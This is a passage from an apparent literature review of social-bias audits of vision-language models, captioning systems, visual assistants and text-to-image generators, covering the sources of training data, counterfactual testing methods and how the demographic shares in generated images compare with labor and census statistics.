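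Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that the source of the data matters most, and that at the same size LAION gives better gender fairness and worse racial skew than OpenAI's data. Their figures for crime labels don't support the second claim. With the larger encoder, switching to LAION instead raised the gender gap from 0.23 to 2.18 and cut the race gap from 5.28 to 2.76. These ratios are also unstable because the larger OpenCLIP models gave crime-related labels to only 3% of about 11,000 faces. That is roughly 330 faces across seven racial groups, so a change of a few faces in one group can move the average a lot.

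The study of 131 models gives firmer evidence on scale because it estimates the effects of data, architecture and size together. Neither the number of parameters nor the amount of training data had a significant effect on association scores, but the choice of dataset did. The finding on the amount of data contradicts an earlier comparison of nine models, in which those trained on more data showed less gender bias.

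Dataset scale may still matter for particular associations. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues tested 43 CLIP models for the snap judgments people make about each other's faces (*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*). The subtler judgments appeared only in models trained on the largest dataset.

Deliberate changes to the data look more promising. Google DeepMind filtered the training data for SigLIP 2, a multilingual CLIP-style model released in 2025, to reduce both gender imbalance and links between gender and occupation. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports how often the model matches random objects, such as cars, with one gender rather than the other. The original SigLIP chose "men" more than 85.5% of the time, 35.5 points from an even split. For a SigLIP 2 model of the same size, the gap was 7.3 points.

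That is a large improvement, but the filter may not account for all of it, because the training method and the mix of languages also changed. The measure also captures only a general bias toward one gender. The fairness section of the report includes no score for stereotyped associations between gender and occupation, which the second part of the filter targets. When Tschannen and colleagues broke down the model's accuracy by household income and by region, they found little or no benefit over the original.

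An outside audit by Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias*, was less favorable. They tested SigLIP 2 and three other multilingual models in ten languages, using FairFace and PATA, and concluded that adapting CLIP to more languages consistently strengthens stereotypes, even in English. The increase was largest in languages with little training data and in languages with grammatical gender. NLLB-CLIP, which uses a single shared encoder for all its languages, carried English gender stereotypes over into languages whose grammar doesn't mark gender. An English-only audit of a multilingual model is therefore likely to understate its bias.

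### Tracing associations to the training data

Hamidieh and colleagues looked for the origin of occupational stereotypes in LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million image-text pairs. They selected captions that contain both a job title and a gendered pronoun. The pronouns were male in 74.2% of these captions for "CEO", and female in 69.0% for "nurse" and 72.1% for "maid", which matches the direction of the models' stereotypes. This method covers only captions with pronouns (about 12,000 for "CEO"), and web captions often say little about the people in the picture.

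Girrbach and colleagues examined the images themselves. They recovered 376 million of the pairs, and an object detector found 277 million people in them. After discarding people who were too small to classify, they had 200 million people in 108 million images. That was too many to label by hand, so they had three visual assistants label the gender of 3 million people. They trained and tested a classifier on 100,000 of these people, nearly all of whom the three assistants had labeled the same way, and used it to label the rest. They labeled race in a similar way.

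About 42% of the people were men and 35% were women, with the rest unclear or mixed. White people made up about 28%, four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. The classifier found no clear sign of race for more than half of the people.

The researchers then selected images whose captions contain any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole collection. The share was 57% higher for men, 51% higher for Black people, and 206% higher, or about three times as large, for Middle Eastern people. It was 22% lower for both White and East Asian people. The person shown could be a victim, a judge or an actor rather than a criminal, but CLIP's training objective doesn't distinguish these cases. The figures are consistent with the strong link between Middle Eastern faces and "terrorist" in OpenCLIP, but not with the high rate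 of crime labels for White faces in OpenAI's audit, which tested a model trained on different data.

To estimate how much of a model's gender bias comes from such patterns, Girrbach and colleagues compared the data with CLIP models trained on it, one word at a time. They used 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", each of which appears at least 100 times in the captions. A word's data bias is the share of women among its images, counting only images that show just women or just men. Its model bias is an effect size for how much closer the word is to photos of women than to photos of men. They fitted a straight line that predicts model bias from data bias, and calculated how much of the variation it explains:

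R² = 1 − Σ (actual − predicted)² / Σ (actual − average)²

R² is 1 if the line predicts every word exactly, and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average. The measured R² was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71, depending on the photos used to measure the model's bias, and was highest for photos from LAION-400M. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. Two versions of Stable Diffusion, which learned from similar data, had R² values of 0.64 and 0.63. Girrbach and colleagues summarize these results as 60–70% of gender bias being linearly predictable from the data.

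That percentage is an R², which describes the differences between words, not the total amount of bias. If training pushed every word toward men by the same amount, the model would be more biased but R² would stay the same. A correlation between data and model is also not always evidence of a stereotype. For example, Hamidieh and colleagues' list of occupations includes "princess", which should be closer to photos of women. The labels may also inflate the percentage. If the classifier, a fine-tuned SigLIP model, makes the same stereotyped errors as CLIP, the data will look more like the model than it is.

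Girrbach and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining 30–40% comes from indirect links. A word that rarely appears with people could pick up a gender association from other words that often appear beside it. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three points. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few captions pair the words with people who aren't White. The best evidence that stereotypes come from the data is therefore about gender, even though some of the strongest associations in the audits involve race.

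### When a biased model selects the data

LAION-400M is not a neutral sample of the web, because its developers filtered it with OpenAI's CLIP. They used CLIP to score how similar each image was to its caption, and kept only pairs that scored above 0.3. They wanted to remove captions that don't describe their images, but a model that associates careers with men may also give a caption about careers a higher score when the image shows a man.

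In *Who's in and who's out*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of filter on DataComp's CommonPool, a public collection for research on data selection. From a version with 12.8 million image-text pairs, they kept the 30% with the highest CLIP similarity, as DataComp's developers had done, and compared how often different groups passed the filter. Amazon's face analysis service supplied gender labels for a sample of images with a single face.

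Filtering increased the excess of images of men over images of women from 42.1% to 63.9%, raising men's share from about 59% to about 62%. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", meaning that a group that already has fewer images also loses a larger fraction of them. The effect also depended on age, with images of women more likely to pass the filter among the young and images of men more likely to pass among people over 20.

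Race followed a different pattern. Images that the researchers' method classified as Black passed most often, followed by Latino, White and Asian. Captions that mention gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than those that mention other identities. Captions in languages other than English also passed less often, at 48%.

The filter also favored some stereotyped pairings. Captions with the words "technology" or "career" were more likely to pass if they mentioned men than if they mentioned women, while the reverse was true for "queen" and "girl". The filtered data would therefore link men with careers more strongly than the web does. But Hong and colleagues didn't train any models, so they couldn't measure how much this affects a trained model.

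The regression on 131 models gives some evidence of how training data affects association scores. It compares average scores across training datasets, using CC12M as the baseline. CC12M's developers replaced names in captions with a generic "person". Scores were 0.33 higher for models trained on LAION and 0.36 higher for those trained on DataComp, both of which were filtered with CLIP. But scores were also 0.35 higher for models trained on OpenAI's original data, which was not filtered with CLIP, so the filtering made no obvious difference.

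The highest figure, 0.61, was for datasets selected by a data filtering network, a model built to choose training data. Some of that figure may not reflect social bias, because the regression also includes tests of whether a model links flowers and musical instruments with pleasant things, and insects and weapons with unpleasant ones. Scores on those tests rise with a model's general accuracy (correlations of 0.44 to 0.82), and these filters produce more accurate models.

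## What have audits of captioning models and visual assistants found?

### Guessing gender from the scene

An early audit, *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), looked mainly at the words captioning models use for a person's gender. It tested a captioning model on MS-COCO photos of men and women, and the model named the wrong gender for 34% of the women and 4% of the men.

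The training photos showed about three men for every woman, so "man" was the safer guess. Objects in the scene also affected which word the model chose. Among captions that mentioned a person and a motorcycle, 40% of the human captions described the person as a man, compared with 81% of the model's. For umbrellas, 40% of the human captions described the person as a woman, compared with 64% of the model's.

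To find out what the model relied on, Burns and colleagues blacked out each photo one small square at a time and recorded how much less likely the words "man" and "woman" became. The square that mattered most was on the person in only 43% of cases, compared with 21% for a random point. Training the model on equal numbers of men and women barely helped, and the error rate for women stayed at 34%. They suggest that the objects were still unbalanced, because a dataset can have as many women as men and still show most umbrellas with women.

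Their own model, Equalizer, had two extra training goals: to give "man" and "woman" equal probability when the person in a photo was covered, and to clearly favor the correct word when the person was visible.

| Model | Photos of | Right gender | Wrong gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Women | 46% | 34% | 20% |
| Standard | Men | 75% | 4% | 21% |
| Equalizer | Women | 57% | 13% | 30% |
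| Equalizer | Men | 59% | 5% | 36% |

Equalizer made far fewer errors about women, but about half of that improvement came from writing "person" or another neutral word. For men, errors didn't fall at all, and 16% of the captions changed from the right gender to a neutral word. Results for the two groups became more similar partly because the model correctly identified men less often. A neutral word is often the best choice when a photo doesn't show someone's gender, but neutral words can also reduce a model's errors without it making better use of the visual evidence about people.

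Some of these photos have no correct gender label. The labels came from human captions, and people often write "man" for a snowboarder whose face and body are hidden. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) compared caption-based labels with labels that workers gave after looking at the people. The two conflicted for only 1.4% of photos, but another 32% couldn't reliably be given a single gender label, for example because the person was too small or the photo showed both men and women. Unclear photos could account for some of the model's errors, but they wouldn't easily explain why its error rate was eight times as high for women as for men.

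### Skin tone and word choice

Zhao and colleagues mainly wanted to study race, which captions rarely mention. Workers labeled the perceived gender and skin color of 28,315 people in 15,762 COCO photos, with three workers for each person. For skin color, they used the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types and was designed to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. The researchers counted types 1 to 3 as lighter and 4 to 6 as darker. Lee and colleagues note that the scale works less well for darker skin.

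Photos of lighter-skinned people were about nine times as common as photos of darker-skinned people. Only 226 photos, or 1.4%, showed darker-skinned women, which leaves few captions to audit for this group.

The researchers then tested six captioning models. Four of them scored 2 to 3 points higher on photos of lighter-skinned people on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches human captions. The gap is small, since all four scored above 90 overall. The two weakest models showed no significant gap on CIDEr, and no model showed one on SPICE, which checks whether a caption has the right objects and attributes. By the SPICE measure, a blind user would get about equally accurate information about both groups.

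To compare word choice in captions of similar scenes, Zhao and colleagues covered the people in each photo, matched every photo of a darker-skinned person with a similar one of a lighter-skinned person, and kept the closest 40% of pairs, or 876 photos. They then trained a classifier to predict skin tone from the common words in a caption. The classifier's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random caption from one group above a random caption from the other, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

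The classifier scored 0.62 on human captions and 0.63 to 0.68 on the models' captions. A second classifier, which used a summary of each sentence's meaning, scored 0.69 on human captions but only 0.52 to 0.56 on the models'. The models therefore used somewhat different words for the two groups but described nearly the same content. For example, one model's captions used "road" more for darker-skinned people and "street" more for lighter-skinned people, even though the places looked alike.

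These differences may not all reflect stereotypes. Covering the people also hid their clothes and much of what they were doing, so two matched photos could still differ in ways that a good caption should mention.

The evidence is weak for Zhao and colleagues' warning that newer models treat the groups more differently. AoANet, a newer model, had the highest word-choice score, 0.68, but this is within the margin of error of the 0.66 for FC, an older model. Oscar, another newer model, scored 0.64. One newer model did add racial or cultural labels to 14 captions, and for 10 of those photos no human caption had such a label. It described one group of people as "indians" with no apparent basis.

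### How much comes from the picture?

Hirota and colleagues' 2022 study of nine captioning models also applied LIC, their measure of the clues that captions add about a person's group, to skin tone. All nine models amplified racial bias, with scores from 4.5 to 8.6. The models' captions gave weaker clues to skin tone than to gender, averaging 33.7 for skin tone and 47.0 for gender on a scale where 25 is unbiased.

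The researchers then covered parts of the photos to find out where the gender clues came from. Oscar's captions scored 48.5 on the original photos. Covering the object most strongly linked with one gender lowered the score to 46.2, and covering the person lowered it to 39.7. With both covered, the score was still 39.0, about the same as for human captions of the full photos. The score for SAT, an older model, fell from 44.4 to 37.2.

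Hirota and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that the language part of the model is a major source of gender bias, though the conclusion may be true. The only object they covered was the one most strongly linked to gender, so a kitchen or a baseball field could still be visible, and an accurate description of either would help a classifier guess the person's gender. The result does show that people and single objects account for less than half of the clues to gender.

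### Changing only the person

Ordinary photos of men and women differ in clothing, setting and many other ways, any of which could affect a model's answer. A counterfactual test tries to avoid this by using sets of images that differ only in the person's perceived gender or race. If the answers differ within many of these sets, perceived gender or race is the likely cause.

Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested four open visual assistants (LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl, InstructBLIP and miniGPT-4) on 50 sets of four images, which they made with the image generator Midjourney. The images in each set show the same scene with either a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman.

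In 20 of the sets, the person could have either of two jobs, such as doctor or nurse for someone in hospital scrubs. Fraser and Kiritchenko asked which job the person had and scored each answer 1 for the job that more men do, −1 for the job that more women do, and 0 for a refusal or another answer. All four assistants had significantly higher average scores for images of men. They tended to call men in scrubs doctors and women in scrubs nurses, and to call a man with a headset a system administrator but a woman with one a receptionist.

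The results for race were less consistent. In 20 everyday scenes, three of the four assistants gave white people higher social status, for example by calling them wealthy or the boss, but the difference was significant for only two. In 10 scenes that could involve a crime, such as a person opening a window, answers to direct questions about whether the person was a criminal did not differ by race.

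Open-ended requests about the same 10 scenes did reveal differences in three of them. When asked to describe or write stories about a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, all four assistants used crime-related words for the Black man, three did for the white man, and none did for the white woman. mPLUG-Owl also described guns that weren't there in two scenes with Black people. But in the ski mask scene, miniGPT-4 treated only the white man as a criminal. With only ten scenes, a few unusual stories can look like a pattern. A multiple-choice audit would have missed these differences whether or not they reflect a real pattern.

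*Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024) repeated the idea with about 171,000 generated images of people at work. The images vary race, gender and physical traits such as age and body size, two at a time. Five open assistants produced more than 57 million responses, and Perspective, an automatic service, rated the toxicity of each from 0 to 1. For each set of images, the researchers subtracted the lowest rating from the highest.

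Most differences were small, but some were large. When asked for five keywords about a person's characteristics, LLaVA-13b had an average difference of 0.20 across sets that vary body type and gender, and a difference of at least 0.39 in the worst tenth of sets. The difference is the gap between a set's highest and lowest ratings, which will usually be wider in larger sets because responses vary by chance. Sets that combine physical traits with race have 30 images and those that combine them with gender have 10, so their scores aren't comparable.

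Images of Black people and obese people drew a disproportionate share of the most toxic responses. Black people appear in one-sixth of the images that vary race and gender, but those images drew 40–50% of the most toxic responses. Obese people appear in one-fifth of the images that vary body type and gender, and those images drew 60–80%. Perspective may rate a word like "fat" as toxic even when it describes the picture, which could explain part of the figure for obese people. It can't explain why assistants also called obese people "lazy" or "unprofessional", or gave them lower ratings for job performance. The numerical ratings otherwise mostly showed no meaningful differences between groups.

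When an image generator changes a person's race, it might also change their clothes or expression, and an assistant could react to that instead. Howard and colleagues partly addressed this by testing the five open assistants on real photos from PATA. The assistants again gave the most toxic responses to photos of Black people, though these photos did not have matched scenes.

Some critics object that race and gender shape a person's whole life, so nobody can change them and keep everything else the same. Howard and colleagues reply that they are changing an image, not a person. Changing the image is enough to test whether an assistant reacts to visible signs of race, but it can't show how the assistant would treat real people whose clothes, homes and workplaces also differ.

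### Jobs, skills and character traits

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* instead tested 22 open assistants on 5,000 real photos, asking about 20 character traits, 21 work skills and 40 occupations. The researchers used another assistant to find and remove photos that seemed to show evidence of a person's job, since this could affect the answers. This removed about half of the PATA dataset. Differences in clothing remained, so some of the gender gaps in the answers could reflect a suit or a dress instead of gender itself.

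The jobs the assistants linked most strongly with men were construction worker, laborer, carpenter, mechanic and chief. For women, they were hairdresser, nurse, designer, secretary and receptionist. These links mostly match the US labor market, where women are 3% of carpenters and 92% of hairdressers.

The assistants followed common stereotypes less closely for skills. They associated "lead" and "work under pressure" with men, but "multitask", "effectively plan" and "communicate effectively" with women. According to the paper's introduction, they associated most of the skills with women, but its detailed results list only five of the 21 for women and two for men. Among character traits, the assistants associated "moody", "arrogant", "stubborn" and "irritable" with men. They associated positive traits more often with women, with exceptions such as "humble".

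The assistants agreed more about traits than about jobs. Every one had a significant gender gap on more than 65% of the traits. For jobs, the share varied widely:

| Assistant | Jobs with a significant gender gap |
|---|---|
| InternVL2 (4B, 8B and 26B) | over 80% |
| LLaVA-1.6 with Hermes 34B | 80% |
| Bunny-8B | 78% |
| LLaVA-1.6 with Mistral 7B | 72% |
| MobileVLM-7B | 55% |
| LLaVA-RLHF-13B | 53% |
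| Other LLaVA-1.5 and MobileVLM models | under 40% |

When an assistant had strong job associations, they usually matched real imbalances in the workforce, so the assistants differed more in the strength of their stereotypes than in the direction. The newest and most capable models had the most gaps, which the study describes as surprising. This may be because these models answer more consistently, which would make even small gaps statistically significant.

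The language model inside an assistant seems to strongly affect its bias. All four LLaVA-1.6 assistants use the same CLIP image encoder, yet the two built on the language model Vicuna were among the least biased of the 22 assistants, while those built on Mistral and Hermes were among the most biased. When Howard and colleagues gave each assistant's language model a written description of the person instead of an image, the differences in toxicity between groups correlated with those of the full assistant at 0.50 to 0.77. Both results fit the finding by Ramos and colleagues that an encoder's bias is a poor guide to the bias of the assistant built on it.

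### When "cannot be determined" is the right answer

The only correct answer to many of these questions is "I can't tell". Ambiguous-question tests, such as SB-Bench, make this explicit by leaving the deciding fact out of the image and question and making "cannot be determined" the correct choice. An assistant that names a person is guessing, and the auditor can check whether its guesses follow a stereotype.

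Fraser and Kiritchenko accept a second kind of fair answer, which lets an assistant be fair without ever refusing. If the image has a relevant clue, such as an expensive suit, the assistant may use it to judge someone's status, as long as it gives the same answers for all four people in the set.

An assistant that usually refuses to guess can get the same bias score as one that always guesses. Suppose an auditor asks 100 ambiguous questions and subtracts the number of answers that go against a stereotype from the number that follow it. One assistant correctly refuses 90 times and follows the stereotype in its other 10 answers, for a score of 10. Another never refuses, and it follows the stereotype 55 times and goes against it 45 times, which also gives a score of 10. An auditor therefore needs to report both the refusal rate and how the remaining answers split.

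An assistant that refused every question would get a perfect score on a test with only ambiguous questions. The test therefore also needs questions that can be answered from the image, such as who is holding a stethoscope, to catch assistants that refuse whenever the image shows a person.

Assistants that refuse to answer more often aren't necessarily less biased. In *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, the InternVL2 assistants chose "unsure" about 25% of the time on average, compared with 9% for LLaVA-1.5, but had significant gender gaps on about twice as many jobs. The study's score counts only "yes" answers, so an assistant that said "yes" about everybody would have no gender gap, even though its answers had no basis.

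Assistants can also refuse requests about some groups more often than others. Fraser and Kiritchenko found that each assistant refused at similar rates across the groups they compared, although the rates ranged from almost zero to about 40% for miniGPT-4 on questions about status. Howard and colleagues found a larger difference between groups in GPT-4o, a commercial assistant that OpenAI released in 2024. When asked for keywords about a person, it refused 4–6% of the time for images of obese people, about five times as often as for other body types. Its toxicity scores were lower than those of the open assistants, but the researchers attribute this at least partly to the refusals. They suspect that a safety filter blocked toxic answers after the model had written them. If so, obese users would see fewer insults but also get less help with their photos.

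Safety filters may also distort answers without causing a visible refusal. Sasse and colleagues tested the May 2024 version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the VisoGender pronoun test. The model chose the female option 95% of the time and was right only about half the time. The researchers think safety filtering is probably the cause. They report a gender gap of −0.92, which by their definition means higher accuracy for men. But a model that nearly always answers "female" must be more accurate for women. The signs of their other VisoGender gaps may also be reversed, so those results are better evidence of the size of a gap than of which gender it favors.

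Commercial assistants are harder to audit in detail than open ones because most don't reveal the probability of each possible answer, which the study of 22 assistants needed. The makers of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash have also since released much more capable models. Changes to the model or its filters could alter these results, so an auditor would have to repeat the tests to learn how current assistants behave.

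## What have audits of image generators found?

When asked for "a photo of a doctor", an image generator will almost always show someone who looks like a man or a woman, with a certain age and skin color. It can't answer "I can't tell", as a visual assistant can when a photo doesn't reveal someone's job. One picture can't reveal a bias, so auditors run the same prompt dozens or hundreds of times, label the people in the images and compare the shares of each group.

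### The first audits

*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2023) tested DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. According to *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026), that audit found that occupation prompts produced pictures closer to historical stereotypes than to the current workforce. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) covered about 150 occupations and found that men and White people dominated the results.

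Later audits have used more images per prompt and a wider range of prompts. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) lists two of them, one with 10 prompts and 100 images per prompt, and the other with 146 prompts and 30 images per prompt.

### The default person

Prompts that mention no job or trait show what a generator draws by default. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested two commercial generators, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each model made 400 images per prompt, for a total of 3,200.

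DeepFace, an automatic face classifier, labeled 95.9% of the people in Gemini's images and 96.9% of those in GPT's as White. It labeled none of the 1,600 people in Gemini's images as Black or Asian. Gemini mostly generated people who looked like women (94%), while GPT mostly generated people who looked like men (71%).

Balestri also measured skin color directly, which is difficult because warm or dim lighting makes the same skin look darker. Balestri first evened out each image's contrast and removed color casts, using the brightest part of the background as the reference for white. Software then located the face and selected the skin, leaving out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. Finally, Balestri grouped the skin pixels by color, averaged the largest groups and matched the result to the nearest shade on several scales, including the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

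GPT's average skin tone was between 3.4 and 3.9, depending on the prompt, and Gemini's was between 4.2 and 5.1. These measurements make the "default white" finding less clear-cut for Gemini. Its images for "a person" averaged 5.1, in the middle of the scale, yet DeepFace labeled nearly all of Gemini's people White. A human viewer might have disagreed with some of those labels, and Balestri reports no human check of them. The shortage of dark skin is clearer. The two darkest of the six Fitzpatrick types made up at most about 6% of the images for any prompt, and GPT produced no images of either type.

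Balestri also reports darker skin for women than for men and suggests that blush and other warm makeup explain part of the difference. GPT's averages don't fit that pattern well, because its lightest average skin tone came from "someone", the only prompt that produced mostly images of women.

Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, preregistered their study. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance result as the one they were looking for. In March and April 2025 they collected 1,344 images from DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). One author labeled gender by hand, and a second agreed on every image in a 20% sample.

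For the prompt "color portrait photograph of a person", 73% of the images showed women, although Weinmann and colleagues had predicted more men. The share was 48% for DALL·E 3, 84% for Midjourney and 88% for SDXL. The researchers suggest that the companies may have overcorrected an earlier male bias, or that the words "color portrait" may make the models more likely to show women.

The largest of these audits also found no gender default shared by all the models. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested four Western and four Chinese generators, using 1,000 faces per model for the prompt "A photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing". Four models drew mostly men, two drew mostly women and two were nearly balanced. The share of women ranged from 3% for Proteus to 95% for SANA, both Western models.

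The models' most consistent default was to show young people. In six of the eight models, people aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80% of the faces. In the two models Balestri tested, the people shown had average ages of 27 and 32. Most of the models Wei and colleagues tested, including most of the Chinese ones, also overrepresented White people compared with the world population. A White default is not inevitable, though, since Hunyuan, a Chinese model, generated Asian people about 90% of the time.

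Wei and colleagues conclude that the country of development matters less than the individual model. Their main statistic overstates this because it compares the gap between the Western and Chinese averages, each taken over four models, with the differences between single models. Averages of several models usually lie closer together than single models do, because opposite biases cancel out. Still, the single models show no clear regional pattern for gender or age.

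They also checked combinations of traits. Multiplying the world shares of people under 40, women and Black people gives an expected 5.3% for young Black women, but the models averaged 1.3%, and four of them generated none. Those four generated almost no Black people of any age or gender, which a count by race alone would also reveal. Stable Diffusion 3.5, by contrast, underrepresented the combination itself. Its own shares of young people, women and Black people would give 2.3% young Black women if the traits were unrelated, but the actual figure was 0.6%.

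### Small changes to the prompt

Adding one word to a prompt can reverse an image generator's gender default. When Weinmann and colleagues changed "person" to "competent person", the share of women in the images fell from 73% to 23%. In SDXL's images, the number of women fell from 56 out of 64 to none. "Warm person", which they expected to increase the share of women, made no significant difference, though the models may have processed "warm" as a reference to temperature and generated people in woolly hats.

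Even swapping near-synonyms in a prompt can change the gender balance of the images. In Balestri's test, GPT Image 1.5 drew men 99% of the time for "a human being" but only 28% of the time for "someone". An auditor who tried only one of these prompts could have reported a strong male or female default, depending on which they chose. Gemini drew mostly women for all four prompts in the test.

Emotion words in a prompt change who appears in the image as well as the expression on the face. Wei and colleagues added six emotion words to their prompt, which brought their total to 56,000 faces. Averaged over the eight models, men made up about 58% of the faces without an emotion word, 74% with "sad" and 80% with "surprised". "Angry" raised the share of people aged 40 to 59 from 8% to 54%, and "disgusted" raised the share of White people from 49% to 81%. "Happy" had the smallest effect.

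These shifts only partly match human stereotypes. People tend to associate anger with men but sadness and fear with women, whereas the generators drew more men for all three. The result for fear is less certain than the others. Several models often drew frightened people with their hands over their faces, and the researchers replaced images in which their software couldn't find a face. If the models drew women in that pose more often than men, replacing those images would have raised the share of men in the sample.

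The language of the prompt can matter just as much. Kolors, a Chinese model, drew 46% women for the English prompt and 0.3% for a gender-neutral Chinese one. The other three Chinese models showed no such change. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) compared English and German prompts for 151 occupations. Switching from English to German raised the share of faces labeled White in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's images from 68% to 97%.

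### Income and skin tone

In *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) tested whether image generators associate wealth with lighter skin. They asked three commercial models for ID-card portraits of people in 210 occupations, described as "from a high income family" or "from a low income family". A second version of each prompt also specified no makeup, a neutral expression and a plain background. Each model generated one image per prompt, which gave just over 2,500 usable portraits in total.

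GPT-5 mini rated the skin tone of each portrait on the Monk scale. The researchers chose it after testing three AI models on a public set of about 1,500 photos of 19 real people with known ratings. They also recruited volunteers at a Munich university to rate photos from the same set, and 60 of them finished, each rating 108 photos.

GPT-5 mini's ratings were off by 0.93 steps on average, compared with 1.46 for the volunteers and 1.20 for the best of them. With the scale reduced to light, medium and dark, GPT-5 mini was right 81% of the time and the volunteers 59%. The volunteers rated only real photos, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate GPT-5 mini is on generated portraits.

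In the results below, "light" means a rating of 1 to 5.

| Generator | Light skin, high income | Light skin, low income | Average difference in Monk steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 100% | 84% | 1.54 |
| GPT-5 Image mini | 98% | 60% | 1.61 |
| Grok 2 Image | 91% | 65% | 0.79 |

Occupation can't explain these differences, because the same 210 jobs appear in both income groups. The stricter prompts seemed to shrink the gap slightly in all three models, but the change was within the margin of error.

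Random rating errors wouldn't favor one income group, but systematic errors could. GPT-5 mini rated skin tone from the whole portrait, including clothes and lighting, so it might rate the same skin as darker on someone who looks poor. Measuring the color of the skin pixels, as Balestri did, would help test this.

### Equal numbers, different portrayals

A generator that draws as many women as men can still portray them differently. Weinmann and colleagues requested 384 portraits each of "a man" and "a woman" and measured three features that psychologists associate with status. Men's faces filled more of the picture on average (13% against 10%), which earlier research linked to seeming more competent. Women tilted their heads further (7.7 degrees against 5.6) and, in the two models that drew smiling people, had broader smiles.

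Only DALL·E 3 showed all three differences between men and women. SDXL framed them alike, and Midjourney tilted men's and women's heads equally. Almost nobody smiled in Midjourney's portraits, while everyone did in DALL·E 3's. That left too little variation to compare smile counts as planned, so the study measured the curve of the lips instead.

Mucher and colleagues also measured how much members of a racial group resemble one another, using embeddings to compare the average similarity of images within a group with their similarity to images of other groups. In all three generators they tested, people labeled Black were more alike than people in the other groups, which could mean that the models depict Black people with less variety. But the face-recognition network that produced some of the embeddings may also be worse at telling Black faces apart, which would make those images score as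 more similar.

### Do generators exaggerate real differences?

A generator reproduces a real imbalance if its images match the actual shares, and amplifies it if its images are more lopsided in the same direction. If 78% of programmers are men, a generator that shows men in 78% of its images of programmers reproduces the imbalance, and one that shows men in 98% amplifies it.

Gupta and Brown found large departures from US labor statistics in images from four versions of Stable Diffusion. They tested 20 occupations with five prompt wordings each, and generated 20 images per wording with each version, or 8,000 images in all. DeepFace labeled 76% of the people as men. On average, the share of women in the images was 20 to 31 percentage points below their share of the workforce, depending on the version.

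Gupta and Brown call this difference the "amplification gap", but the name fits only some of the jobs:

| Job | Women in the US workforce | Women in the images, range over four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 16% | 3–4% |
| Programmer | 22% | 0–3% |
| Scientist | 48% | 1–18% |
| Nurse | 87% | 58–65% |
| Hair stylist | 92% | 30–48% |

The models are better described as leaning toward men at work than as exaggerating every occupational stereotype. Their images overstate the male majority among engineers and programmers, and show a large male majority among scientists, even though that workforce is nearly balanced. The images also understate the female majority among nurses and show mostly men as hair stylists, although most people in that job are women.

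Labeling errors could account for some of that lean. One author checked DeepFace's labels on a small sample of 50 images and agreed with 48. The researchers ran DeepFace with a setting that returns a label even when it finds no face, so a helmeted figure seen from behind could count as a man. Such errors are unlikely to explain gaps of 40 points or more, but they could affect smaller gaps.

By contrast, Klassert and colleagues found no increase in gender bias when they compared five generators with German employment statistics. In technical and engineering jobs, all the models except Playground 2.5 drew a smaller share of men than the statistics show.

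The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Klassert and colleagues compared whole sectors instead of single jobs. If a generator drew every nurse as a woman and every surgeon as a man, it would exaggerate both imbalances, but its average for healthcare could match the statistics. Their 151 occupations also matched the official categories only approximately. Some of their German prompts used feminine job titles, which would raise the share of women if the averages include those prompts. Their study is evidence against a strong male lean in every generator, but it can't rule out amplification within particular jobs.

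For race, the answer varies even more by model. Mucher and colleagues compared three generators with US census data for 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, using 100 images for each. They measured the mismatch with total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × Σ |share in the images − share in the census|

On average, 31% of the images from FLUX Schnell would have to show a different group to match the census. The average was also 31% for Google's Imagen 4 Fast, and it was 45% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo.

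Compared with the census, Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Imagen all drew too few Black people, and Imagen drew only 172 in 15,000 images. FLUX and Imagen drew too many White people, whereas Stable Diffusion drew too few and often overrepresented Asian people, including among chief executives. All three came fairly close to the census for software developers. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled the race of the people in the images. Its agreement with two human raters was substantial overall but poor for Hispanic people, so the figures for that group are unreliable.

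An audit's result also depends on the population chosen for comparison. Wei and colleagues found that some Western models produced far too many images of White people compared with the world population, but came closer to the populations of the US and Europe. The excess of young adults remained whichever population was used.

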